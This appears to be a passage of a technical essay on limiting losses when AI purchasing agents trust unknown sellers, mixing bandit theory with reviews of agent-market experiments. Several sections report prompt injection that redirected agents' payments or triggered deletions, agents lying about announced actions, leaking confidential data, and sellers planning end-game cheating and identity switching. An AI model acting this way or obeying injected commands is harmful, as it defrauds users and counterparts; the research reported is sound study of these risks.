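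An entry fee of at least $b$ removes the profit from fraud, but the right fee differs between sellers. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. Deterring a poor cheat takes a fee of about 1, and deterring a rich one takes about 100. A poor player would not pay 100 to join, because it earns only about 10 from cooperating for ten rounds. A refundable deposit costs honest sellers less, but someone has to decide who forfeits it.

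Friedman and Resnick propose verifying identity through "once-in-a-lifetime" names. An intermediary checks who applicants are and certifies one name per person in each market. A cryptographic method lets the intermediary sign the name without seeing it. Players who use ordinary names can still take part, but nobody cooperates with them. The scheme restores almost full cooperation without dues or fees.

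An attacker with a verified identity can still cheat once, or pay to use other people's identities. For AI agents, the verified identity has to be that of the person or company responsible, because anyone can copy a program. If a buyer on Moltbook had allowed a loss of 0.5 per owner instead of per agent, its maximum possible loss would have fallen from 750,000 to 8,500. That is still far too much for a company willing to lose 10, so it would also need a budget shared across all owners.

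### Sellers that fail together

Sellers with different owners can fail for the same reason if they run on the same AI model. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined records of AI agents working on different tasks after an attacker had planted an instruction in a resource the agents shared. On average, a planted instruction led to the same outside action, such as a payment or a deletion, in 84% of the runs exposed to it.

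Sellers may still cheat or fail together even if they use different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Both studies measured mistaken answers from models that have since been replaced, so they don't show how often today's sellers would cheat or fail together.

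Correlation reduces what an agent can learn from its trials. If $m$ results have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they contain about as much evidence as

$$\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent results. With $\rho = 0.5$, trials with twenty different sellers tell the agent about as much as 1.9 independent trials would about how reliable such sellers are in general. Any number of trials is worth less than 2. Methods that apply what they learn about one seller to another will be overconfident if they ignore this.

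References have the same weakness. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had an AI model read a memo about a fictional company and estimate the company's revenue up to 32 times. A method that treated the estimates as independent produced intervals meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. They contained it 94% of the time with one estimate but only 26% with 32. With sixteen estimates, each from a separate memo with its own evidence, they contained it 93% of the time.

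An agent can't detect this problem from the reports alone. Suppose two references are each right 70% of the time, and both recommend a seller that the agent initially thought was as likely to be trustworthy as not. If the references are independent, their shared recommendation is right about 84% of the time. If one copied the other, the recommendation is right only 70% of the time, but the agent sees the same two reports in either case.

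Dividing capital among sellers also protects the agent less when the sellers' failures are correlated. If each of two sellers has a 10% chance of exhausting its share, the agent has a 1% chance of going bankrupt when they fail independently, but up to a 10% chance when they fail together. A shared trust budget still limits the total loss, provided the agent assumes the worst possible loss on every unfinished trial.

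A company can also cap its total exposure to sellers that use the same model, for example at 3 out of a budget of 10. This requires reliable information about which models the sellers use, and Bara points out that even accurate records of where reports came from can't rule out an unknown common cause. A cautious company would treat all unfamiliar sellers as if they could fail at the same time, which leaves honest newcomers competing for one small budget.

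## What the guarantees cost in numbers

Whether a small budget is enough depends on how many failed trials it has to cover and how long the agent must wait between them. Under a percentage floor that lets the agent give up a share $\alpha$ of its safe income, the agent must make $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ safe purchases for each total loss, which is 9 if $\alpha$ is 0.1, 19 if it is 0.05 and 99 if it is 0.01. An agent that buys one batch a day with $\alpha = 0.01$ can have three or four total losses a year without breaking the floor.

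The waiting time for losses of other sizes depends on the supplier's payoff, $\mu_0$. After $t$ rounds the agent may be at most $\alpha\mu_0 t$ behind. If $\mu_0$ is 0.5, the agent must wait 20 rounds before it can risk a loss of 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$, and 200 rounds at $\alpha = 0.01$.

In a variant by Garcelon and colleagues, the agent has to meet the floor only on set dates. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a steady supplier, it can explore freely for the first tenth of the first period. If checks come every 30 rounds, it can lose the whole batch in each of the first three rounds and still pass the first check by buying from the supplier in the other 27. It still makes nine purchases from the supplier for each batch it loses, but it learns about the sellers 27 rounds earlier.

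### How many trials it takes to judge a seller

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of the number of trials. If a seller's batches are independent, are worth between 0 and 1 and average at least 0.5, the chance that $n$ of them average $0.5-\Delta$ or less is at most $e^{-2n\Delta^2}$. For 95% confidence that a seller is worse than the supplier, this has to be 5% or less, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{2\Delta^2} \approx \frac{1.5}{\Delta^2}.$$

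A fraud who never delivers has $\Delta = 0.5$, so the agent needs 6 trials and loses 3. A seller who averages 0.4 has $\Delta = 0.1$, so the agent needs 150 trials and loses 15. The total loss is about $1.5/\Delta$, so the agent loses more when identifying a slightly bad seller than when identifying an outright fraud.

| Seller's average | Trials | Total loss | Rounds needed at α = 0.1 | Rounds needed at α = 0.01 |
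|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 60 | 600 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 15 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.49 | 15,000 | 150 | 15,000 | 30,000 |

The last two columns count both the trials and the safe purchases needed to offset them, with no margin for bad luck. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a seller who averages 0.49 stays above the floor of 0.45, so the agent needs no safe purchases and the total is just the number of trials.

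A trust budget of 10 would be enough to test three frauds. With a seller who averages 0.4, it would run out after about 100 trials, before the agent had enough evidence to judge the seller.

The figures for the subtle case are optimistic because they assume that the seller's observed average matches its true one. A seller who averages 0.4 will do better than that in about half of all samples. To catch such a seller 95% of the time, while wrongly rejecting one as good as the supplier at most 5% of the time, the agent can set the cutoff at 0.45. By the same inequality, it then needs 600 trials and loses 60 over them. The agent also has to fix the number of trials in advance, because if it checks after every delivery and stops as soon as the seller looks bad, it will reject good sellers more than 5% of the time.

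### When a regret bound becomes useful

The regret bounds in the literature are much larger than these figures. Wu and colleagues tested Conservative UCB, their algorithm for steady sellers, with a supplier who averages $\mu_0 = 0.5$, one seller who averages 0.6 and three who average 0.4. They set $\alpha = 0.1$ and, for a run of $n$ rounds, a failure probability of $\delta = 1/n$. Their regret bound has three parts, in which $\Delta_i$ is how far option $i$ falls short of the best one and $L$ sets the width of the confidence intervals. Ordinary learning contributes $4L/\Delta_i + \Delta_i$ for each seller who is worse than the best option. The floor adds $2(K+1)\Delta_0/(\alpha\mu_0)$, where $K$ is the number of sellers and $\Delta_0$ is the supplier's gap, plus $\frac{6L\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0\max(\Delta_i,\,\Delta_0-\Delta_i)}$ for each seller.

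In the test, $\Delta_0$ is 0.1 for the supplier, the gaps for the sellers are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and $\alpha\mu_0$ is 0.05. The bound becomes

$$\underbrace{3\left(\frac{4L}{0.2}+0.2\right)}_{60L+0.6}+\underbrace{\frac{2\times 5\times 0.1}{0.05}}_{20}+\underbrace{\frac{6L}{0.05}\left(1+3\times\frac12\right)}_{300L}=360L+20.6.$$

With the simple confidence interval, $L = 2\ln(Kn^3/\delta) = 2\ln(4n^4)$, which is about 76.5 at 10,000 rounds and gives a bound of about 27,500. Wu and colleagues also give a tighter interval, for which $L$ is about 18.1 and the bound about 6,500. Compared with the best seller, an agent that never explored would lose 1,000, and one that always bought from a 0.4 seller would lose 2,000. Both bounds are larger than these losses.

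| Rounds | Loss from never exploring | Bound, simple interval | Bound, tighter interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 27,500 | 6,500 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 34,200 | 7,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 40,800 | 8,500 |

Learning is guaranteed to be worthwhile only once the bound on its loss falls below the loss from never exploring. The two are equal when $0.1n = 360L + 20.6$, which gives about 380,000 rounds with the simple interval and 74,000 with the tighter one. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, these rise to about 3.8 million and 700,000.

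The floor accounts for most of this, contributing $300L + 20$. But with the tighter interval, ordinary learning alone contributes about 1,085 at 10,000 rounds, already more than the agent would lose by never exploring.

The bound allows for noise as large as that of a normal distribution with variance 1. If batches are always worth between 0 and 1, the confidence intervals can be half as wide, which makes $L$ a quarter as large. The bound then becomes useful after about 84,000 rounds with the simple interval and about 17,000 with the tighter one.

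For sellers who may change at will, Wu and colleagues' bound for adversarial payoffs is too loose to be useful in practice. With the same values of $K$, $\mu_0$, $\alpha$ and $\delta$, it is about 91 million at 10,000 rounds, and it drops below a loss of 0.1 per round only after about six billion rounds. The floor holds from the first round, so the company is protected against loss long before it has any useful assurance that the agent will find a better seller.

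### What learners lost in simulations

Simulated learners did far better than these bounds. Over about 4,000 runs per setting, Wu and colleagues found that Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of plain UCB, which has no floor. Not knowing the supplier's payoff in advance made relatively little difference.

Conservative UCB was still more cautious than the floor required, because it underestimated its budget. Garcelon and colleagues measured how much their two changes helped on problems with ten options, whose average payoffs they drew at random between 0.25 and 0.75. The fourth-best option was the baseline, $\alpha$ was 0.05 and each run lasted a million rounds. The tighter estimate of the budget cut Conservative UCB's regret by 43%. Falling back on the most promising option the budget allowed, instead of the baseline, cut it by 12%. Both changes together cut it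 by more than 51%. These figures come from the problem, out of 70, where the combined method helped least.

The size of each improvement depends on the problem. In a test with 30 options described by 100 features each, nearly all of a 38% improvement came from the better choice of option. In another test, based on real ratings of 40 jokes, the algorithm had to learn a new user's taste while staying within 1% of a baseline, the tenth-best joke. The improved method had less than half the regret of CLUCB, the earlier algorithm for options with features.

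Deb and colleagues ran two tests in 2026 in which learners saw only which of two items a simulated user preferred. Each test had 10,000 rounds and 50 random instances. An item's value was a weighted sum of its features in one test and came from a more general class of functions in the other. The performance ratio in the table is the learner's running total divided by the baseline's.

| | Weighted sum | General functions |
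|---|---|---|
| Share α the learner could give up | 5% | 2% |
| Lowest average ratio without a floor | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Lowest average ratio with a floor | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret with a floor, relative to none | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
| Regret of always using the baseline, relative to no floor | 4.9 times | 6.6 times |

Without a floor, the learners broke the limit only early on, for about 100 rounds in the first test and 190 in the second. With a floor, the learner in the first test could fall 5% behind the baseline but on average fell less than 1% behind. In the second test, it stayed ahead of the baseline throughout, but its regret was 2.69 times as high as without a floor. When Deb and colleagues loosened the limit to 5% or more in the second test, or reduced the number of items from 40 to 10, the learner with a floor did at least as well as the one without.

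The theory's guarantees did not apply to the learners in these tests. Deb and colleagues tuned the width of the confidence intervals on separate runs, and in the first test the conservative learner used intervals only a twentieth as wide as the theory requires. It still stayed above the floor.

All these environments were stationary. Options had fixed average payoffs or, in the preference tests, came from a fixed distribution, and the user's tastes were fixed. No option built up a good record and then cheated. A regret ratio of 1.39 or 2.69 therefore measures the floor's effect on regret when nobody tries to exploit the learner. Removing all the excess caution would also be unsafe. In the earlier example of a seller who cheated after 200 good rounds, Conservative UCB pulled back quickly only because it had never given the seller full credit.

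### The price of coverage

The algorithm of Müller and colleagues keeps baseline regret below a constant, but its ordinary regret over $T$ rounds with $A$ options is on the scale of $R = \sqrt{2T\ln A}/\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the baseline's coverage, not a failure probability. With two options and $\delta = 0.01$, $R$ is about $118\sqrt{T}$. The agent can lose at most 1 a round, so $R$ gives no useful bound until it falls below $T$, after about 14,000 rounds. If the seller is better than the supplier by 0.25 a round, never exploring loses $0.25T$, and $R$ falls below that only after about 222,000 rounds.

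The full bound is several times larger than $R$ because the algorithm can go through up to $\lceil\log_2 R\rceil$ phases before the learner takes over completely, and each phase can add about $2R$ to the regret. This bound falls below $T$ only after about 22 million rounds.

Lower coverage reduces what a fraud can take per round, but it slows learning so much that the total loss rises. With two options, $R$ falls below $T$ after $2\ln 2/\delta^2$ rounds. If the other option is a fraud, the baseline loses $0.5\delta$ per round compared with always using the supplier.

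| Coverage δ | Rounds until R falls below T | Baseline's loss to a fraud by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 139 | 7 |
| 1% | 13,900 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1.39 million | 693 |

A company should therefore use high coverage for a short time if it wants the learning guarantee to take effect early, and low coverage if it cares mainly about losses over a fixed number of rounds. With DUET, the algorithm by Hu and colleagues, lowering coverage from 1% to 0.1% raises the limit on expected baseline regret over 10,000 rounds from 48 to 56, but reduces the amount a fraud could take from the baseline itself, from 50 to 5. The limit on total expected loss relative to the supplier therefore falls from 98 to 61, but the scale of ordinary regret roughly triples.

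### A hundred strangers

The cost of a percentage floor grows in proportion to the number of strangers. *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* puts the extra regret at the order of

$$\frac{A\,\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)},$$

where $A$ is again the number of options and $\Delta_0$ is the supplier's gap to the best one. The paper proves a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. For a supplier worth 0.5, the formula gives these amounts per stranger, without constants and logarithms:

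| Best seller's average | Extra regret per stranger, α = 0.1 | Extra regret per stranger, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 3 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 190 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 196 |

Wu and colleagues' simpler figure of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ per stranger would be 20 in the first column and 200 in the second. It is close when the best seller is much better than the supplier, but too high when the two are almost equally good and $\alpha$ is not very small.

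Suppose there are a hundred strangers, the best averages 0.75 and the agent has 10,000 rounds. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the floor adds about 1,700 to the regret and ordinary learning adds $\sqrt{AT} = 1{,}000$, for a total of about 2,700. Never exploring would lose only 2,500, so the guarantee gives the agent no reason to explore. With ten strangers, the total falls to about 480, and exploring is clearly worthwhile.

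The same paper shows that an agent can save up before exploring without the large penalty of BudgetFirst, which saves enough to cover the learner's worst regret over the whole run. In Wu and colleagues' test case, leaving out constants and logarithms, that takes 4,000 rounds of a 10,000-round run and 40,000 rounds of a million-round run. But a learner that is going to beat the supplier falls behind only for a while, so the agent needs to save only enough to cover the largest shortfall, which takes about 530 rounds however long the run is. The agent must know $\Delta_0$ to calculate this in advance. If it doesn't, it can estimate its budget as it goes, with regret of the same order.

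An agent needs a still larger budget to judge every stranger reliably. If it tests a hundred sellers at 95% confidence and all of them are as good as the supplier, it will wrongly reject about five. To keep the chance of even one such mistake below 5%, it needs 16 trials instead of 6 to reject a fraud, and 380 instead of 150 to reject a seller who averages 0.4. Testing a hundred frauds would then use 800 of the budget, which takes 16,000 rounds to accumulate at $\alpha = 0.1$.

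But an agent looking for one good seller can accept rejecting some others by mistake. Suppose good sellers deliver a perfect batch three times out of four and otherwise nothing, and the agent drops anyone whose first two batches both don't arrive. It loses only 1 to each fraud, or 100 to a hundred of them, and wrongly drops one good seller in sixteen. The rule works less well against sellers who are only slightly bad. One who delivers a perfect batch two times out of five, and so averages 0.4, passes 64% of the time.

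### Making trials cheaper

Smaller first deals reduce the loss in proportion to their size, provided a small order is as informative as a large one. If the agent can judge quality just as well from a tenth of a batch, it loses 0.3 instead of 3 when it exposes a fraud. If it buys the other nine-tenths from the supplier, it also needs no safe purchases beforehand to meet a 90% floor.

If the agent sees only the combined result, such as how well a finished machine works, small orders increase the total loss from learning. As with the stage-wise floors, the agent needs a hundred times as many trials. Each trial loses a tenth as much, so the total loss is ten times higher.

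Buyers can reduce their losses by pooling their records. Ten buyers who each test the same fraud separately lose 30 in total, but if they share their results they lose 3, or 0.3 each. Their records have to be nearly independent, though. If the results have a correlation of 0.05 with one another, any number of them is worth fewer than 20 independent ones, by the formula in the previous section. That is enough to identify a fraud, which takes 6 independent results, but not a seller who averages 0.4, which takes 150.

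With paid verification, the agent pays a fee instead of taking the loss from a trial. Suppose an inspector charges 0.01 per batch to measure, before the agent buys anything, what a seller would deliver. The table compares the cost of reaching a verdict at 95% confidence.

| Method | Fraud | Seller who averages 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batches | 3 | 15 |
| Tenths of a batch, equally informative | 0.3 | 1.5 |
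| Tenths of a batch, same noise as a whole batch | 30 | 150 |
| Whole batches, results shared by ten buyers | 0.3 per buyer | 1.5 per buyer |
| Inspections at 0.01 each | 0.06 | 1.5 |

An inspection is worth buying if it costs less than the agent would expect to lose in a trial. That limit is 0.5 for a seller who is certain to be a fraud and 0.1 for a seller who averages 0.4. If one stranger in ten is a fraud and the rest are as good as the supplier, a trial loses 0.05 on average, so the limit is 0.05. If the honest strangers average 0.6, a trial gains 0.04 on average even counting the frauds, and the agent would pay for inspections only to protect its budget.

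## How AI agents extend trust now

An agent built on a language model decides whom to trust from its instructions and any record of past dealings, unless someone adds a rule that determines this. Since 2025, researchers have been testing what such agents do without a rule.

### Paying to check a teammate

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Yujiao Chen, June 2026) measures trust by how often an agent pays to check a teammate's work. In the experiment, four agents must enter a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent has an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. It can see which agents have endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles, but not the answer itself.

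Each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to solve another agent's puzzle for itself, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents who escape keep their unspent coins, and the rest score zero.

Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth follows a script, so Chen controls when its answers are wrong. An agent that skips a check saves a coin but risks a volunteer's life on a teammate's answer. Some models check strangers far more than others, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but carries nothing over from earlier games. The table gives the three agents' combined number of checks per game, on average.

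| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable partner, the first four models cut their checks by about 60–85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks by less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that reduction is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how much it checked.

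After a single early mistake, Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it would with a stranger, GPT-5.1 lost part of its trust, and Sonnet's average number of checks hardly changed. In most models, checking declined over the ten reliable games that followed but stayed higher than with a partner that had a clean record. Later failures could also break established trust. When the partner failed twice after three good games, Opus made 2.5 checks per game instead of 1.3.

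After a partner failed, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused their renewed checking on that partner. GPT-5.1 spent 7% of its checks on that partner's puzzle in the memoryless games and 48% after the mistake. The two Claude models kept spreading their checks across the whole team.

Chen also varied the timing of two failures. When they came in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit, compared with 24% when they came in games 1 and 5. For Opus the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was almost the same either way, so clustering changed whom these models checked more than how often they checked. A plain trust budget would treat the two histories alike, because two equal losses use up the same amount of it regardless of timing. A budget whose old surplus expires could react more strongly to the cluster.

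GPT-5.1 earned the most coins in all six scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest. In the scenarios with failures, Flash made three times as many checks as GPT-5.1 and volunteered half as often. Its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of their deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Such rounds also caused most deaths for every other model (68–83%).

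The game penalizes caution heavily because it has no safe option. An agent that passes may die as a result, whereas the purchasing agent can always go back to its supplier for 0.5. Flash's losses are therefore weak evidence of how much a buyer would lose by checking too much. The samples are also small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failure. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and the scripted partner never tried to win trust in order to abuse it.

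### Trust scores and what agents do with them

Agents can also lie about what they will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. The rate ranged from 0% to 62% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 15% to 97% for GPT-5.2 and from 10% to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. In the games with the most broken promises, over 90% of them were already in the private plan. (The plans are text the model wrote, so they may not show how it actually reached its decision.)

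The most lopsided results came from the Diner's Dilemma, where the agents split a restaurant bill. Each earns 3 if everybody orders the cheap meal and 2 if everybody orders the expensive one, but any one agent earns more by ordering the expensive meal. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others promised to, and the others then broke their promises. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 a round among four GPT agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents.

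Ordering the expensive meal guarantees a player at least 2 per round, whatever the others do. Over ten rounds, Llama earned about 12 less than this security level when playing with GPT and about 20 less with Claude. The shortfall did not close, although Llama saw everyone's actions and payoffs after each round. A trust budget of 4 would have ended its cooperation within a few rounds.

The agents also rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. When Claude and GPT played together, these ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4, though every agent kept ordering the expensive meal and earning 2. The only change was that they began announcing their orders honestly. The ratings tracked whether agents kept their word, which is useful to know but is little help in predicting the payoff from dealing with them. The study covers three models and ten rounds, and the payoff gaps were much smaller in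 the other games.

An accurate opinion of a counterpart may not change what an agent does, either. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) had five agents negotiate twenty deals in a row and repeated the series ten times. Each deal needed four votes out of five, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents updated a trust score for each of the others. By the fifth negotiation, they gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82% of assessments.

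Yet the scores alone did not significantly raise the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. Agents sometimes trusted the agent proposing a deal but still voted against the deal, hoping for better terms, which gave the saboteur the second vote it needed to block it. When the researchers added instructions on how to use the scores, Grok 4.1 Fast's agreement rate in one setting was 68.5%, compared with 45.5% without any trust scores.

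Sarker and colleagues tested whether the new instructions helped only by producing better scores. They gave agents the old scores with the new instructions, and in the same setting agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on how the agents had formed their scores. The same instructions had much less effect when every score was fixed at 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less than Grok and showed no significant gain in the other setting. The main analysis covers only these two models because the others already agreed almost every time or often accepted deals they should have refused.

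A trust budget avoids part of this problem because it turns a record directly into permission or refusal, so the model doesn't have to work out what a score of 0.3 implies. It would not have helped the negotiators who trusted a proposer and held out anyway.

Trust can also concern what information an agent shares. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) ran 1,488 simulated conversations in which one agent asked another for help with a task that involved confidential data. For example, a project manager needs the team's total payroll for a budget, and the agent that holds the records might send every name and salary. The study set the second agent's trust to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and counted how often it revealed more than the task required.

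| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The design partly accounts for the rise, because the trust setting also controlled how strictly the agent screened requests and how much detail it gave. The table therefore shows the effect of telling an agent to be trusting, not how agents come to trust. Xu and colleagues also report that trust helped the agents finish their tasks, but the success rates they quote for Llama are the same as its leak rates, so the size of that benefit is unclear.

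Splitting the confidential data among several agents cut Llama's rate at high trust from 71% to 38%. The split works somewhat like a cap on exploitable trust, because no single agent can reveal all the data. At low trust, it raised the measured rate from 5% to 15%, which the researchers attributed to the extra messages the agents had to exchange. A guardian agent that checked replies before they were sent had about the same effect at high trust.

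### Buying from sellers who cheat

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors through businesses' agents. In their descriptions, some of the businesses' agents claimed fake awards, invented reviews, falsely warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants or used prompt injection, hiding commands to the customer's model in the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these attacks, but hidden commands often made GPT-4o and two small open models send all their payments to the dishonest business.

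The agents resisted lies but still accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that reached 100% in some conditions. An agent that takes the first acceptable offer explores very little, whatever its budget. The customers had no history of earlier dealings, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents would learn to avoid a seller who cheated them.

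In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested buyers who did have a history. Their market comes closest to the conservative bandit setting. Four buyers and four sellers, all running on GPT-5.1, met for sixteen rounds. In each round, a buyer had a small or a big problem with equal probability and didn't know which. A seller could apply a cheap treatment, which fixes only small problems, or an expensive one, which fixes both. A buyer received 10 minus the price if its problem was fixed and lost the price if it wasn't. The baseline is the certain 1.6 a buyer received for staying out of the market.

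Sellers instructed to maximize their own payoff almost always applied the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Buyers then earned $5-p$ on average at a price of $p$, so they would have done better to stay out whenever the price was above 3.4. Prices started higher and fell to between 4 and 6, yet almost every buyer bought from the fourth round on.

When buyers could recognize individual sellers from round to round, the four buyers earned a total of 55 over sixteen rounds, compared with the 102 they would have earned by staying out. Each buyer could see its own past choices and payoffs in every round but still kept buying.

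At a price of 5, a failed treatment leaves a buyer 6.6 behind the baseline. Under a 10% floor, the buyer would have had to stay out for 41 rounds before taking that risk, so it would never have bought in a 16-round market. That would have been the right decision here, but a floor this strict would also have kept it from buying from honest sellers.

The result does not hold in every condition. Buyers who could not tell these sellers apart earned 160, well above the baseline. When sellers had no instructions about their aims, buyers earned 184 if they could recognize the sellers and 103 if they couldn't. When sellers were told to maximize the joint payoff of buyer and seller, buyers earned about 405. All these results come from one model and fifteen simulated markets per condition.

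### How these habits compare with a trust budget

GPT-5.1's buyers did respond to risk. They stayed out while prices were high and came in as prices fell, and a lower price means less exploitable trust in each purchase. But they reacted only to what the next purchase could lose, whereas a trust budget adds that to what earlier purchases have already lost. Llama's agents in the Diner's Dilemma also kept losing after ten rounds of evidence, so neither case suggests that these models kept a running total of their losses and acted on it.

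There is limited evidence that models start by extending a small amount of trust. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a game in which two firms each choose how much to produce, and a larger combined output lowers the price for both. Both agents began at 5, the output at which neither gains by changing alone. In the second round, one agent cut its output to 4 while the other stayed at 5. The first agent cut to 3.75 in the third round, and the second cut to 4 in the fourth. In the fifth round, both produced 3.75, the output that gives them the highest joint profit.

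The paper's formulas imply that each agent's profit is $x(15-x-y)$, where $x$ is its own output and $y$ the other's. If both had stayed at 5, the first agent would have earned 25 per round. It earned 1 less than that in the second round and about 1.6 less in the third, but was almost even overall after the fourth and ahead after the fifth. These early losses resemble the small opening investments in the theory of risk capital, except that nothing limited how much the agent could have lost if its partner had never responded. The example also covers only a single game.

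None of these experiments varied the size of a past loss on its own, so it is still unclear whether models react to it. In the escape game, for instance, every mistake put the volunteer at the same risk. The experiments also didn't test the case that trust budgets are meant for, in which a buyer chooses the size of each order and the seller behaves well for a long time, then cheats on a large one.

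That case is plausible. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market with GPT-4o agents as both buyers and sellers. Only the seller had information about the quality of its goods, but buyers could see its past ratings. The researchers did not instruct the sellers to cheat. When asked for their plans, all of the sellers gave plans that included exploiting the last rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and about 63% gave plans that included returning under a new identity to escape a bad record.

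### Limits outside the model

An instruction such as "never risk more than $100 on a new seller" is text that the model reads along with the seller's messages. The model may forget it, misjudge whether it applies, or follow a hidden command that contradicts it. If the payment software enforces the limit, a payment that exceeds it won't go through even if the model is completely deceived, because the software checks the amount and the recipient and doesn't read the seller's messages.

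In Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, how reliably agents followed an instruction depended heavily on the model. Each agent had a private minimum and was supposed to reject any deal below it. With GPT-5.4-mini without extended reasoning, 68% of the agreements included an agent that had accepted less than its minimum. With reasoning, the share fell to 15%, and it was zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning. A few lines of code that refused any agent's vote for a deal below its minimum would have made the share zero for every model.

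Lei and colleagues tested enforcement on the seller's side. In one version of their market, a seller could back its description with a stake of $8, which went to the buyer if the buyer challenged the sale and the description proved false. Selling poor goods as good ones earned the seller $6, and an honest sale of good ones earned $4. If buyers challenge a fraction $c$ of false descriptions, a lying seller earns $6-8c$ on average, so an honest sale earns more once $c$ exceeds one quarter.

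Average counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and buyers' total gains nearly doubled. There were only five runs of each version, and the result is sensitive to the set-up. In later runs, where sellers could exchange messages and faced financial pressure, counterfeit sales averaged fewer than ten even without stakes. When the pressure came from a price war, stakes made little difference.

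Payment companies now offer controls that resemble parts of a trust budget. Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens, introduced in September 2025, let an agent pay without seeing the customer's card details. Each token works only for a particular seller, up to a set amount and until a set date. A seller given a token for the price of one batch therefore can't take more than that, even if it persuades the agent to pay more.

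Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from September 2025, uses signed mandates. A customer who will be present for the purchase approves the exact items and price. A customer who wants the agent to buy later signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline. The signature is a code that only the customer's private key can produce, and it no longer matches if anybody changes the terms, so a merchant or bank can check that the customer authorized a purchase without trusting the agent. However, a valid mandate doesn't show that the seller will deliver.

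Identity schemes mostly protect the parties that agents deal with. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, shopping agents sign their requests so that merchants can distinguish them from malicious bots. This doesn't help the purchasing agent judge whether an unknown seller is honest, or whether ten sellers are part of the same fraud.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without anyone approving individual deals. Anthropic settled the accounts afterwards with gift cards, and its report doesn't explain what would have stopped an agent from overspending. The traders were colleagues, and Anthropic deliberately limited how adversarial the market was, so the budget was never tested against fraud.

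In parallel runs, some employees had a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for about $2.70 more and bought it for about $2.50 less, where the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger one did. A limit on each purchase would not catch a loss this small and regular, and the owner might not notice it either.

A spending limit also differs from a trust budget because it counts all the money spent, rather than only the shortfall from what the usual supplier would have provided. Under a $1,000 limit, an agent can place ten $100 orders whether all of them arrive or none do. To enforce a trust budget outside the model, software would need data on what each delivery was worth and what the usual supplier would have provided. Payment systems record neither, and a mandate for a single purchase has no running total.

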